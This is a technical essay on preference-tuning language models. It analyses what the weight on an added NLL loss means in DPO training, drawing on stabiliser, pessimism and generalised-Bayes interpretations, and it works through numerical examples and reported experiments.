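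Adding the NLL loss does change that, because the pull on the chosen response's log-probability becomes $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h) + \alpha$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO part falls from 0.05 at the start of training to about 0.012 when $h$ reaches 20, but the NLL part stays at $\alpha$. The NLL loss also penalises the fall in log-probability. In the example above, the polite note lost 10 units of log-probability. When $\alpha = 0.1$, this raises the weighted NLL loss by 1, which is more than the 0.57 by which widening the gap lowered the DPO loss.

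On this account the right $\alpha$ depends on how badly training would otherwise go. That depends partly on where the responses came from, which is no evidence of how reliably anyone judged them. Yan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model, Baichuan2-13B, on mathematics problems. GPT-4 gave full marks to 32.2% of its answers before DPO. The figure rose to 37.1% when both responses in each pair came from the larger model in the same family, whose outputs resemble its own. It fell to 26.8% when the chosen responses were the dataset's solutions and the rejected ones came from an unrelated model. The effect was much smaller for the 33-billion-parameter model, where the two kinds of data gave 47.5% and 46.6%.

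The same paper tries another stabiliser, giving the chosen and rejected responses separate coefficients, $\beta^+$ and $\beta^-$. With $\beta^+$ at 0.1, lowering $\beta^-$ slowed the suppression of rejected responses, though poem-writing scores stopped improving consistently once $\beta^-$ fell below about 0.08. Unequal coefficients cannot describe a rater, because the probabilities of each response beating the other need not add up to 100%. If the policy has raised the log-probabilities of two responses by 10 each, coefficients of 0.1 and 0.08 give each a 55% chance of beating the other, for a total of 110%. The method may still train a good model, but its loss is no longer the negative log-probability of anybody's choices.

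Timing raises a similar difficulty. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) splits each DPO update into a part that raises the chosen response and a part that lowers the rejected one. At checkpoints during training, Wang and colleagues estimated whether each part moved the model towards the responses the model would eventually give. On prompts unlike the training prompts, the raising part did this early in training, while the lowering part worked against that movement. Later the roles reversed. They describe the lowering part as more like a regulariser early in training, and report better results when they vary its strength by stage. Varying the strength this way makes sense for a stabiliser, but would make little sense as a claim about raters, who had made all their judgements before training began.

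### When a fall is only to be expected

A fall in the probability of the chosen responses isn't always a fault. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) argue in *From r to Q* that the choice of reference policy causes implicit rewards to decline during DPO training. The implicit reward of a response is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so when it falls for the chosen responses, their probability has fallen too.

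We can see why from the definition of KL divergence. Suppose the developer has already run supervised training on the chosen responses, and it worked, so that the reference policy produces such responses as often as they occur in the data. The average change in their log-probability is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0$$

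The average starts at zero, and any change to the policy can only lower it, because supervised training had already made the chosen responses as probable, on average, as they could be.

Suppose a prompt has two chosen responses that are equally common in the data, but one is better than the other. A policy that shifts from 50:50 to 90:10 in favour of the better response has improved, yet the average log-probability of the chosen responses has dropped by 0.51. The average also drops when a policy shifts probability onto nonsense, so it is not enough on its own to distinguish the two cases. A weight large enough to prevent every drop would also prevent the improvement.

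By the same algebra, the average NLL loss over the chosen responses in this situation is a constant plus $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. Adding the loss with weight $\alpha$ therefore adds a second penalty for leaving the reference policy. DPO's derivation already includes one, with the divergence in the other direction, $\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. The new penalty is especially severe when the policy stops giving responses that the reference policy gives. Its gradient is zero on average at the start of training, and it pulls the policy back only once the policy has begun to move.

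When the reference policy already matches the demonstrators, the NLL loss is a regulariser in the strict sense. The reading of $\beta$ as a rationality ratio also fails in this case, because the demonstrations then reveal no reward. A developer who runs supervised training on the chosen responses and then reuses them in the NLL loss has good reason to call $\alpha$ a regularisation weight.

### The reasoning experiments of 2024

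Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on the combined loss in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They started with Llama-2-70B-Chat, a now outdated model, and had it write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset. A solution counted as a winner if its final answer matched the known one and as a loser if it didn't. They added the dataset's own written solution to the winners, so that every problem had at least one, and formed ten winner-loser pairs per problem.

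They then trained on the DPO loss plus an NLL loss on the winning solution, with the NLL term divided by the solution's length in tokens. The resulting model wrote new solutions for the next round and served as that round's reference policy. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%.

The first round can be compared with other ways of using the same kind of data. All figures are percentages of test questions answered correctly.

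| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge (science) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| NLL on winning solutions only | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO only | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| NLL on winning solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO and NLL together, first round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

On GSM8K, DPO without the NLL term made the winning solutions less probable as training went on, especially when the model had first gone through supervised training on them, which is the case where the argument from KL divergence predicts a fall. Adding the term made them more probable. The gap between winning and losing solutions kept growing in both cases, so DPO's objective was being met with or without the term. Supervised training alone had a different weakness, because it raised the probability of the losing solutions as well as the winning ones.

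Pang and colleagues conclude that their method needs the NLL term, and for GSM8K the evidence is strong. Neither loss alone came close to the two together, and training with one after the other did not help. The evidence is less clear on the other tasks. On ARC-Challenge, the combined loss beat the better of the two DPO runs by only 1.3 points. On MATH, it beat imitation alone by 0.9 points, so most of the gain there could have come from copying correct solutions rather than from stability. The experiment shows that the term helped, but not that it helped by keeping the probability of correct solutions from falling.

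The experiment by Pang and colleagues shows that the combined loss can be useful where there is no human noise for its coefficients to measure. A program judged the responses by comparing final answers, so it would give the same verdict every time, and the model itself wrote nearly all the demonstrations. Pang and colleagues also say that the supervised term may not be necessary when the responses come from other models, since the solutions in their own experiment all began with a reasonably high probability.

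Meta's developers gave similar reasons for adding an NLL term on the chosen responses, with a weight of 0.2, to the DPO training of Llama 3 in 2024. They said the term stabilised training by preserving the desired format of responses and keeping the probability of the chosen responses from falling. They made no claim about how reliable their annotators were.

### Pessimism about an uncertain reward

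The stabiliser view explains why a developer might want some NLL loss, but it gives no formula for the weight. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) derives one. A limited set of comparisons is consistent with many rewards. If no rater ever saw a certain kind of response, its estimated reward could be far too high, and a policy that maximises the estimate will overoptimise by exploiting such errors. The paper's remedy is to choose the policy that does best when the reward is as unfavourable to it as the data plausibly allow.

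Let $L_C(r)$ be the average Bradley–Terry loss of a reward $r$ on the comparisons, and let $\pi_{\text{base}}$ be a baseline policy, to be chosen later. Liu and colleagues set $b_C$ to one, so $\beta$ is also the KL coefficient. The problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\;\Big\{\eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}[r(x,y_0)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big) + L_C(r)\Big\}$$

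An imaginary adversary picks the reward. It can lower the policy's score by reducing the reward of responses the policy tends to produce, but $L_C$ penalises it if the reward then fits the comparisons poorly. When $\eta$ is small, the adversary has to stay close to the best-fitting reward, and as $\eta$ grows, it can accept a worse fit to lower the policy's score further.

The baseline is needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Without it, the adversary could lower every reward by the same amount and make any policy look terrible. The baseline may also help explain where the imitation comes from. A policy identical to the baseline matches its expected reward under every $r$, so the adversary cannot push that policy below the baseline.

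To turn this into a usable loss, Liu and colleagues first swap the order of the maximum and the minimum. The swap is valid if the set of possible rewards is compact and meets a convexity condition. Rewards that are linear in fixed features can meet it, but nothing guarantees it for the rewards that a particular neural network can represent. After the swap, the inner problem is the one that DPO solves exactly. The best policy for a reward $r$ is $\pi_r \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, with normalising constant $Z_r(x)$, and the value it achieves is $\beta\log Z_r(x)$. What remains is

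$$\min_{r}\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-r(x,y_0) + \beta\log Z_r(x)\big] + L_C(r)\Big\}$$

Now substitute $r = \beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z_r$, as in the derivation of DPO. The two terms in $\log Z_r$ cancel. The reference policy contributes a constant, which has no effect on the minimum, and $L_C$ becomes the DPO loss. With the trainable policy in place of $\pi_r$, the result is

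$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + \eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)\big]$$

The mixing weight is therefore $\alpha = \eta\beta$. If the baseline is the distribution of chosen responses, this is the loss that developers had been using to keep training stable. The derivation includes no demonstrator. The NLL loss comes from the adversary, so it would be there even if nobody had written a demonstration.

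Liu and colleagues also explain why tuning $\beta$ cannot replace the NLL term. For a single comparison, $\beta$ changes the size of the DPO gradient but not its direction, which always raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The NLL term adds a component that raises the chosen response's probability in absolute terms.

### How much caution, and how it performed

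Their main theorem says how to set the coefficients for $N$ comparisons:

$$\eta = \frac{1}{(1+e^{R})^2}\sqrt{\frac{24\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{N}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $R$ is the largest reward allowed (the smallest is zero), $\mathcal{N}$ measures how rich the set of possible rewards is, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The appendix proof omits the factor containing $R$ from $\eta$, but the theorem's bound requires it. With these settings, the learned policy's expected reward falls short of a competing policy's by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The competing policy can be any policy whose responses the comparisons cover well enough.

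Multiplying the settings for $\beta$ and $\eta$ shows that $\alpha$ shrinks like $1/N$, again up to logarithms. With a hundred times as many comparisons, $\beta$ and $\eta$ should each be about a tenth as large, and $\alpha$ about a hundredth. If we sum the DPO loss over all comparisons instead of averaging it, the weight on the NLL loss becomes $N\alpha$, which hardly changes with $N$. Pessimism therefore works like a prior belief of fixed strength, which a large enough dataset overwhelms.

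The recommended $\eta$ still depends partly on an assumption about raters, because of the factor containing $R$. With $b_C$ set to one, $R$ limits how decisive raters can be. If $R = 1$, they never prefer one response to another more than 73% of the time, and if $R = 3$ the limit is 95%. Raising $R$ from 1 to 3 divides the recommended $\eta$ by about 32. The factor comes from a worst-case step in the proof, so its size may not mean much. But the comparison loss is a model of human choice, so a regulariser built on it shares some of that model's assumptions.

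Liu and colleagues tested the loss on two 7-billion-parameter models, using the chosen responses as the baseline. As expected, the chosen responses kept a notably higher probability than under DPO alone. When GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers on 150 held-out examples, it preferred the version with the NLL term 56% of the time for the first model and 54% for the second. With 150 examples the standard error is about 4 points, so neither result is clearly different from an even split. Scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, rose from 7.28 to 7.38 for the first model and from 7.69 to 7.92 for the second. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures wins against a GPT-4 model, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for the first model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the second. All the differences favour the NLL term, but most are small.

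The experiments don't test the theorem's advice about scale. The first model's dataset had about 60,000 prompts and the second's, to judge by its name, about 7,000. On the theorem's scaling, the smaller dataset calls for an $\eta$ nearly three times as large. Liu and colleagues chose $\eta$ by performance on held-out data and settled on 0.005 for both. (Their list of training settings gives 0.01 and 0.05 for "eta", which contradicts the text and is probably a misprint for $\beta$. If so, the formula puts the NLL weights at 0.00005 and 0.00025.)

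### Why imitate the chosen responses?

The pessimism argument explains why an NLL loss should be added to DPO when all the data are comparisons, and why its weight should shrink as those comparisons accumulate. It also covers the toy case in which DPO, trained on a single comparison, could move probability onto a third response that no rater had seen. With the NLL term, the best policy gives the winner all the probability.

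But that policy guards only against uncertainty about the unseen response, and the NLL loss makes it rely more on a label that may be wrong. Liu and colleagues give the three responses true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, so a rater who follows their model prefers the best response to the second best only 62% of the time. In the other 38% of cases, the single comparison favours the second-best response, and the combined loss gives that response all the probability for any positive $\eta$.

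A deeper gap concerns the choice of baseline. Liu and colleagues require only that the comparisons cover it, and offer the chosen responses as an example. The rejected responses can meet the same condition, since every comparison contains one. If we use them as the baseline, the derivation still holds and gives a DPO loss plus an NLL loss that imitates the rejected responses. The guarantee would have the same form and the same $1/\sqrt{N}$ rate, because the weight on this NLL loss also fades as the data grow. So the theorem does not explain why a developer with a finite dataset should imitate the chosen responses rather than the rejected ones.

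The obvious reason to imitate winners is that they tend to be better. This assumes something about people, namely that raters favour higher rewards, so $b_C$ is above zero. That is a much weaker assumption than a particular value of $b_C/b_D$, and few people would dispute it. Still, the regulariser view needs a model of demonstrators once someone has to say which responses deserve imitation, because the quality of a baseline depends on who wrote its responses and who selected them.

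### Two readings of one loss

Nothing prevents both readings from holding at once, and a short derivation shows how they combine. Suppose a developer has $N_D$ real demonstrations and $N_C$ comparisons, and the demonstrators behave like the trained policy, so that $\lambda = 1$. The joint likelihood then adds an NLL loss with weight $N_D/N_C$ to the average DPO loss. Now let the adversary from the pessimism argument choose a reward that has to fit both kinds of data, with the demonstrators as the baseline. The extra loss does not involve the policy in the inner problem and is convex in the reward, so the earlier steps still work. They give

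$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + \left(\frac{N_D}{N_C} + \eta\beta\right)\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_D \mid x)\big]$$

One part of $\alpha$ reflects the amount of evidence about the reward, and the other reflects caution. With 10,000 demonstrations, 50,000 comparisons and $\eta\beta = 0.05$, $\alpha$ is 0.25. Someone who sees only the 0.25 can't recover the two parts, and could attribute all of it to either one.

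The readings have different implications when the amount of data changes. If both datasets grow tenfold, $N_D/N_C$ stays at 0.2 while the cautious part shrinks. The difference is sharper for $\beta$. If $\beta$ is a rationality ratio, it describes the people who supplied the data, so collecting more judgements from the same people should not change it. In the theorem, however, $\beta$ falls like $1/\sqrt{N}$. A developer could hold $\beta$ at the true ratio and let only $\eta$ shrink, but the bound on the policy's shortfall contains the term $\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi$ is the competing policy. With $\beta$ fixed, that term remains however many comparisons the developer collects.

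## Why a loss weight is not the same as a rationality coefficient

Lowering the mixing weight $\alpha$ does not model the demonstrators as less reliable, though a developer who thinks they were careless might expect it to. The weight multiplies the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, while the demonstrators' rationality coefficient $b_D$ is inside the log-likelihood and changes which reward best explains the demonstrations.

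### The term that a weight leaves out

For demonstrators with exponent $\lambda$, the log-likelihood contains the term $-\log Z_\lambda(x)$, where $Z_\lambda(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_\theta^{\lambda}$ over all responses. That sum also appears in a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, define the Rényi divergence of order $\lambda$ as

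$$D_\lambda(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{1}{\lambda - 1}\log \sum_y P(y)^{\lambda}\, Q(y)^{1-\lambda}$$

With the policy as $P$ and the reference policy as $Q$, the sum is $Z_\lambda$, so $-\log Z_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,D_\lambda(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. Substituting this gives the exact log-likelihood, an identity derived here for demonstrators:

$$\log \pi_D(y_D \mid x) = \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_D \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_D \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, D_\lambda(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

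Rényi divergence is never negative, and at order one it equals the KL divergence.

When $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, the reference term is a constant, but the Rényi term grows as the policy moves away from the reference. Multiplying the NLL loss by $\lambda$ keeps the first term of the identity and drops the Rényi term, which would have rewarded a policy sharper than the demonstrations.

The exact likelihood favours a sharper policy because demonstrators with $\lambda = 1/2$ respond half as strongly to reward as the trained policy does. If these demonstrators lean towards a response, the policy should lean towards it more strongly.

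Suppose the reference policy gives three responses, A, B and C, equal probability, and their shares of the demonstrations are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Minimising the NLL loss alone gives a trained policy whose probabilities match those shares. Multiplying the loss by 0.5 or 100 doesn't move its minimum. But if the rationality coefficient $\lambda$ is 0.5, the demonstrators' probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the trained policy's, so the trained policy's probabilities are proportional to the squares of the shares. Dividing the squares, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, by their sum, 0.46, gives probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

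The terms of the identity, averaged over the demonstrations, show why the sharper policy wins at $\lambda = 0.5$:

| Policy's probabilities for A, B and C | $\lambda\log\pi_\theta$ | $(1-\lambda)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Rényi term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | −0.449 | −0.549 | 0.055 | −0.943 |
| 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | −0.510 | −0.549 | 0.161 | −0.898 |

The sharper policy's weighted log-likelihood is lower by 0.061, but its Rényi term is higher by 0.106, which more than offsets the difference. van Erven and Harremoës show that when the comparison distribution is uniform, as it is in this example, a higher Rényi divergence is equivalent to a lower Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability.

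The identity also holds when $\lambda$ is above one, but then $1-\lambda$ is negative and the Rényi term becomes a penalty. Demonstrators with $\lambda$ above one respond to reward more strongly than the policy does, so the policy should be flatter than the distribution of their responses. At $\lambda = 2$, the same shares imply policy probabilities of about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

The gradient gives another view of what a weight omits. Differentiating the identity with respect to the policy's parameters gives

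$$\nabla \log \pi_D(y_D \mid x) = \lambda\Big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_D \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_D}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]\Big)$$

Training on the exact likelihood raises the probability of the demonstration and lowers that of the responses the modelled demonstrators would typically give. The second effect comes from subtracting the average gradient of the policy's log-probability over the modelled demonstrators' responses. At $\lambda = 1$ the modelled demonstrators respond exactly as the policy does, and this average is zero because the policy's probabilities always sum to one. At any other $\lambda$ the average generally isn't zero, and estimating it requires samples from a distribution that is neither the policy nor the reference.

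Zeng and colleagues describe a related procedure for learning a reward from demonstrations. It raises the reward of the demonstration and lowers the reward of a response that the policy has generated. This procedure is correct for $\lambda = 1$. For demonstrators with other values of $\lambda$, the generated response would have to come from $\pi_D$.

### Where a weight does measure reliability

The idea that a weight measures reliability is a reasonable one to carry over from other statistical models. Suppose several instruments measure the same length $\theta$ with normally distributed errors. The log-likelihood of a reading $x$ from an instrument with error variance $\sigma^2$ is

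$$-\frac{(x-\theta)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \log\sigma + \text{constant}$$

If we know each instrument's $\sigma$ and only want to estimate $\theta$, an instrument's reliability affects the estimate only through the factor $1/(2\sigma^2)$ on its squared error, so in this case the loss weight does measure reliability.

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, derive the same factor in a different way. Bayesian inference updates a prior distribution over the parameters by multiplying it by the likelihood of the data. Their generalisation replaces the likelihood with $\exp(-w\,\ell)$, where $\ell$ is any loss that connects the data to the parameters and $w$ is its weight. One way they suggest to set $w$ is to match the expected losses from the data and the prior. For squared error and a normal prior, this gives $w = 1/(2\sigma^2)$.

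The first theorem in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2026) shows that updating with a weighted loss agrees with ordinary Bayesian updating only if $\exp(-w\,\ell)$ is a probability distribution over the data, up to a factor that doesn't depend on the parameters. Language-model losses fail this condition. Squared error meets it because the integral of $\exp(-w(x-\theta)^2)$ over $x$ is the same for every $\theta$.

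For the NLL loss with weight $\alpha$, the condition requires a function $g(y)$ that makes $\sum_y g(y)\,\pi_\theta(y)^{\alpha}$ the same for every policy. If a policy always gives one response, the sum equals $g$ at that response, so $g$ must be constant. Then $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)^\alpha$ must also be the same for every policy, which happens only at $\alpha = 1$. In the example above, with $\alpha = 0.5$, the sum is 1.64 for the policy that copies the demonstrations and 1.47 for the sharper one. So if $\alpha \neq 1$ and the policy can be any distribution, the weighted NLL loss for one demonstration isn't its negative log-probability under any model of the demonstrators.

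(McAlinn and Takanashi also offer a simpler test, which leaves out $g$ and requires the plain sum to be constant. As stated, that test is too strict. Adding a term that depends only on the data can make a genuine likelihood fail it, although the theorem itself allows such terms.)

Their example of a loss that fails uses normal data with mean zero and an unknown $\sigma$. The loss sums $y^2/(2\sigma^2)$ over the observations but omits the $\log\sigma$ term that belongs to the likelihood. Minimising this loss sends $\sigma$ to infinity, whereas maximising the full likelihood sets $\sigma$ to the root mean square of the data. Omitting the term was harmless when we were estimating a length with known errors, but not when we want to learn the width of the distribution. Training on demonstrations is closer to the second problem, since the demonstrations also have to determine how sharply the policy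 should concentrate its probability.

McAlinn and Takanashi conclude that a likelihood fixes its own scale, while the weight on any other loss is part of the decision problem and someone has to calibrate it. They recommend that researchers report the weight and how they chose it. Their account of the weight fairly describes $\alpha$ as developers use it.

Wang and colleagues, whose account of implicit reward connects supervised training with DPO, derive a supervised objective in which $\beta$ plays a different role than it does in DPO. In DPO, $\beta$ is inside the logistic function and affects the optimum. In their supervised objective, it multiplies $\log \pi_\theta$ and has no effect on the optimum, and under plain gradient descent it only changes the size of each step. They recommend a lower learning rate for supervised training, and report that the win rate after subsequent DPO training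 rose in one case from 15.6% to 21.5%. With AdamW, which Zeng and colleagues call the default optimiser for language models, the weight on a loss has almost no effect unless there is a second loss, because the optimiser divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients.

### When changing the weight changes the answer

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, which are equally likely under the reference policy. Demonstrators write A 80% of the time, and raters prefer A to B 60% of the time. Let $p$ be the trained policy's probability of A. Since the reference is uniform, the quantity $h$ in the DPO loss is the log-odds of A, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

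The average NLL loss is lowest at $p = 0.8$, where $h = \log 4 \approx 1.386$. The average DPO loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta h) = 0.6$, which means $\beta h = \log 1.5 \approx 0.405$. The two losses have the same minimum if

$$\beta = \frac{\log 1.5}{\log 4} \approx 0.29$$

At that value, $\alpha$ makes no difference to the optimum, since a policy that minimises both losses also minimises any weighted sum of them. At other values of $\beta$ the losses disagree, and $\alpha$ determines the compromise. Setting the derivative of the combined loss to zero gives

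$$\beta\,[\sigma(\beta h) - 0.6] + \alpha\,[\sigma(h) - 0.8] = 0$$

which we can solve numerically for the policy's probability of A:

| Mixing weight $\alpha$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.29$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Setting $\beta = 0.1$ greatly understates the raters' sensitivity to reward relative to the demonstrators'. The model therefore infers a very large difference in reward from the raters' modest 60% majority. As $\alpha$ falls and the comparisons dominate, the policy moves towards 0.98, the value DPO alone would give. Setting $\beta = 0.5$ overstates the raters' relative sensitivity, so the policy moves in the opposite direction as $\alpha$ falls.

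No value of $\alpha$ can correct for a wrong $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the model fits the demonstrators fairly well but predicts that raters prefer A only 54% of the time. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.01 raises that prediction to 58%, but the model then predicts that demonstrators write A 97% of the time. Changing $\alpha$ only changes which group the model fits badly, while setting $\beta = 0.29$ fits both.

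The argument also holds for more than two responses. If the model is correctly specified and data are ample, the same policy fits both the demonstrations and the comparisons, so both losses have zero gradient at that policy and the optimum is the same for every positive $\alpha$. If the optimum changes with $\alpha$, the model is misspecified. When demonstrators and raters do act on one reward as the model assumes, the only possible error is in the ratio $\beta/\lambda$, which equals $\beta$ with a plain NLL loss.

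That makes sensitivity to $\alpha$ a useful diagnostic, but it can have several other causes, including sampling error. In the example, with the correct $\beta$, 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 comparisons, the two separate estimates of A's probability would typically differ by about 4 percentage points. With $\beta = 0.1$ and unlimited data, they differ by 18 points. A developer would need to know how large a difference sampling error produces before interpreting a difference as a sign of the wrong $\beta$.

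Another cause is that the two groups don't share a reward. Suppose that on a second prompt demonstrators again choose the better response 80% of the time, but raters prefer it 75% of the time. The losses for that prompt agree at $\beta \approx 0.79$. No single $\beta$ removes the sensitivity on both prompts, so the ratio can't be the only problem. With only one pair of responses, some positive $\beta$ always reconciles the two groups if both favour the same response, so their agreement doesn't test the model.

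Reusing the chosen responses as demonstrations also makes the trained policy sensitive to the loss weight, for reasons unrelated to demonstrators. If every comparison is between A and B and raters prefer A 60% of the time, then 60% of the chosen responses are A. The NLL loss pulls the policy's probability of A towards 0.6, while DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ pulls it towards 0.98. Because the same judgements supply both datasets, the two targets agree only at $\beta = 1$, however reliable the raters are.

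In practice, training also usually stops before reaching the optimum, so the final model depends on the path training takes as well as on where the minimum is. The mixing weight affects both, but an argument about minima covers only the location of the minimum.

### Near the reference policy the two look alike

There is one region where scaling a loss and scaling its coefficient have nearly the same effect. Let $\Delta$ be the reward difference in favour of the response that won a comparison. For small $\Delta$, the log-likelihood with coefficient $b$ inside is

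$$\log\sigma(b\Delta) \approx -\log 2 + \frac{b\,\Delta}{2} - \frac{b^2\Delta^2}{8}$$

and the log-likelihood with weight $w$ outside is

$$w\log\sigma(\Delta) \approx -w\log 2 + \frac{w\,\Delta}{2} - \frac{w\,\Delta^2}{8}$$

If the rationality coefficient $b$ equals the loss weight $w$, the terms in $\Delta$ are identical, so the gradients are equal at zero reward. The curvature comes from the terms in $\Delta^2$ and grows linearly with $w$ but with the square of $b$.

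The curvature of the loss determines where training settles, because it sets how quickly the gradient shrinks as the estimated reward difference grows from zero. Suppose raters prefer A 60% of the time. A loss weight of 0.1 reduces the gradient and the curvature by the same factor, so the estimate settles at 0.405, as it would with a weight of one. A rationality coefficient of 0.1 reduces the initial gradient by a factor of ten and the curvature by a factor of a hundred, so the estimate settles at 4.05, ten times as large.

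We can see the two separate by following the pull of a single comparison as the reward difference grows, with $b$ and $w$ both at 0.1:

| Reward difference $\Delta$ | Pull with coefficient 0.1 inside | Pull with weight 0.1 outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.0007 |

The demonstrators' likelihood behaves in the same way. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so the modelled demonstrators equal the policy for every $\lambda$, and the average in the exact gradient is zero. The remaining term, $\lambda\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_D \mid x)$, is the gradient of an NLL loss with weight $\lambda$. A developer who trains briefly and keeps the policy close to the reference could therefore interpret a small $\alpha$ as describing unreliable demonstrators with little error. For the same reason, experiments in which the policy barely moves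 can't show whether a coefficient acts as a loss weight or a rationality coefficient.

The different growth rates also reflect a general property of likelihoods. Under a correct model, the average squared gradient of the log-likelihood equals its average curvature. Changing $b$ multiplies both by $b^2$ to leading order near zero reward, and the equality still holds. Changing $w$ multiplies the squared gradient by $w^2$ and the curvature by $w$, so the equality holds only at $w = 1$.

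### Weights as counts and discounts

The simplest statistical interpretation of a weight is as a number of observations. Doubling the weight on a set of demonstrations has the same effect on the summed loss as including each of them twice. If A appears in 80% of 1,000 demonstrations, the standard error of that share is about 1.3 percentage points. At a weight of 0.1, they count as 100 demonstrations, and a standard error calculated from the weighted loss rises to 4 points, while the estimated share remains 80%.

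Bissiri and colleagues use this equivalence to calibrate a weight. If the prior is the same loss applied to an imagined observation, an analyst can decide how many real observations the prior should count as, and that number fixes the ratio of the weights. In a combined loss, $\alpha$ similarly sets how much the demonstrations count relative to the comparisons, after adjusting for response length and dataset size.

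The other meaning is a discount for data that the model describes badly. Statisticians raise the likelihood to a power $w$, which multiplies the log-likelihood by $w$:

$$p_w(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto f(\text{data};\theta)^{w}\; p(\theta)$$

Here $p(\theta)$ is the prior. Much of this literature calls $w$ the learning rate, though it is unrelated to an optimiser's step size. According to *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions* (2021), if $w$ is too large, the posterior concentrates tightly around the best-fitting parameters, and if it is too small, the prior has more influence and the posterior is usually more spread out.

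Holmes and Walker (2017) point out in *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model* that, for regular models, the posterior converges on the same parameters for any positive power $w$. Those parameters minimize the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model. The power controls how fast the analyst learns, but not what the analyst would learn from unlimited data. The three-response example, in which every weight returned shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, is a special case of this result.

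"Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model" (Holmes and Walker, 2017) proposes a way to set $w$, the power to which the likelihood is raised. It measures information by the squared gradient of the log-likelihood, averaged over the prior, and chooses $w$ so that the weighted information in the actual data matches the amount expected if the model were true. If the model is correct, the estimated $w$ approaches one as data accumulate.

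In their main illustration, they fit a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of counts equals their mean, to 1,000 simulated counts with a mean of 3.33 and a variance of 14.44. For these values, their formula gives a power of about 0.68. The data are more scattered than the model allows, so an analyst who gave each count its full weight would be overconfident.

For demonstrations, this approach separates careless demonstrators from a misspecified model. If demonstrators are very unreliable but still follow the Boltzmann formula with a small $b_D$, the model is correct and the right power is one. A power below one would be appropriate if, say, ten writers had each produced a hundred demonstrations that repeated the same habits. Those 1,000 demonstrations might carry little more information than ten independent ones, even if every writer were excellent.

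A stronger claim is that small powers can correct bias as well as overconfidence. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) attributes to Grünwald and van Ommen the claim that a sufficiently small power repairs certain biases caused by a misspecified model. *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) applies the idea to models with several components, reducing the influence of some of them on the joint result. A developer who has two datasets and distrusts one is in a similar position. The paper argues that because the power corrects Bayesian inference, analysts should choose it by an external criterion, such as predictive loss on test data, rather than estimate it by ordinary Bayesian means.

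Developers who tune $\alpha$ on held-out performance are doing something similar, and this literature gives them a good reason to do so. But the tuned value then measures how much weight the data should have for a particular purpose, given an imperfect model. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) notes that existing methods for estimating the power reflect different goals, and that none had estimated it jointly with parameters inside the loss. A combined objective poses this kind of problem when $\alpha$, outside the loss, and $\beta$, inside it, are both adjustable.

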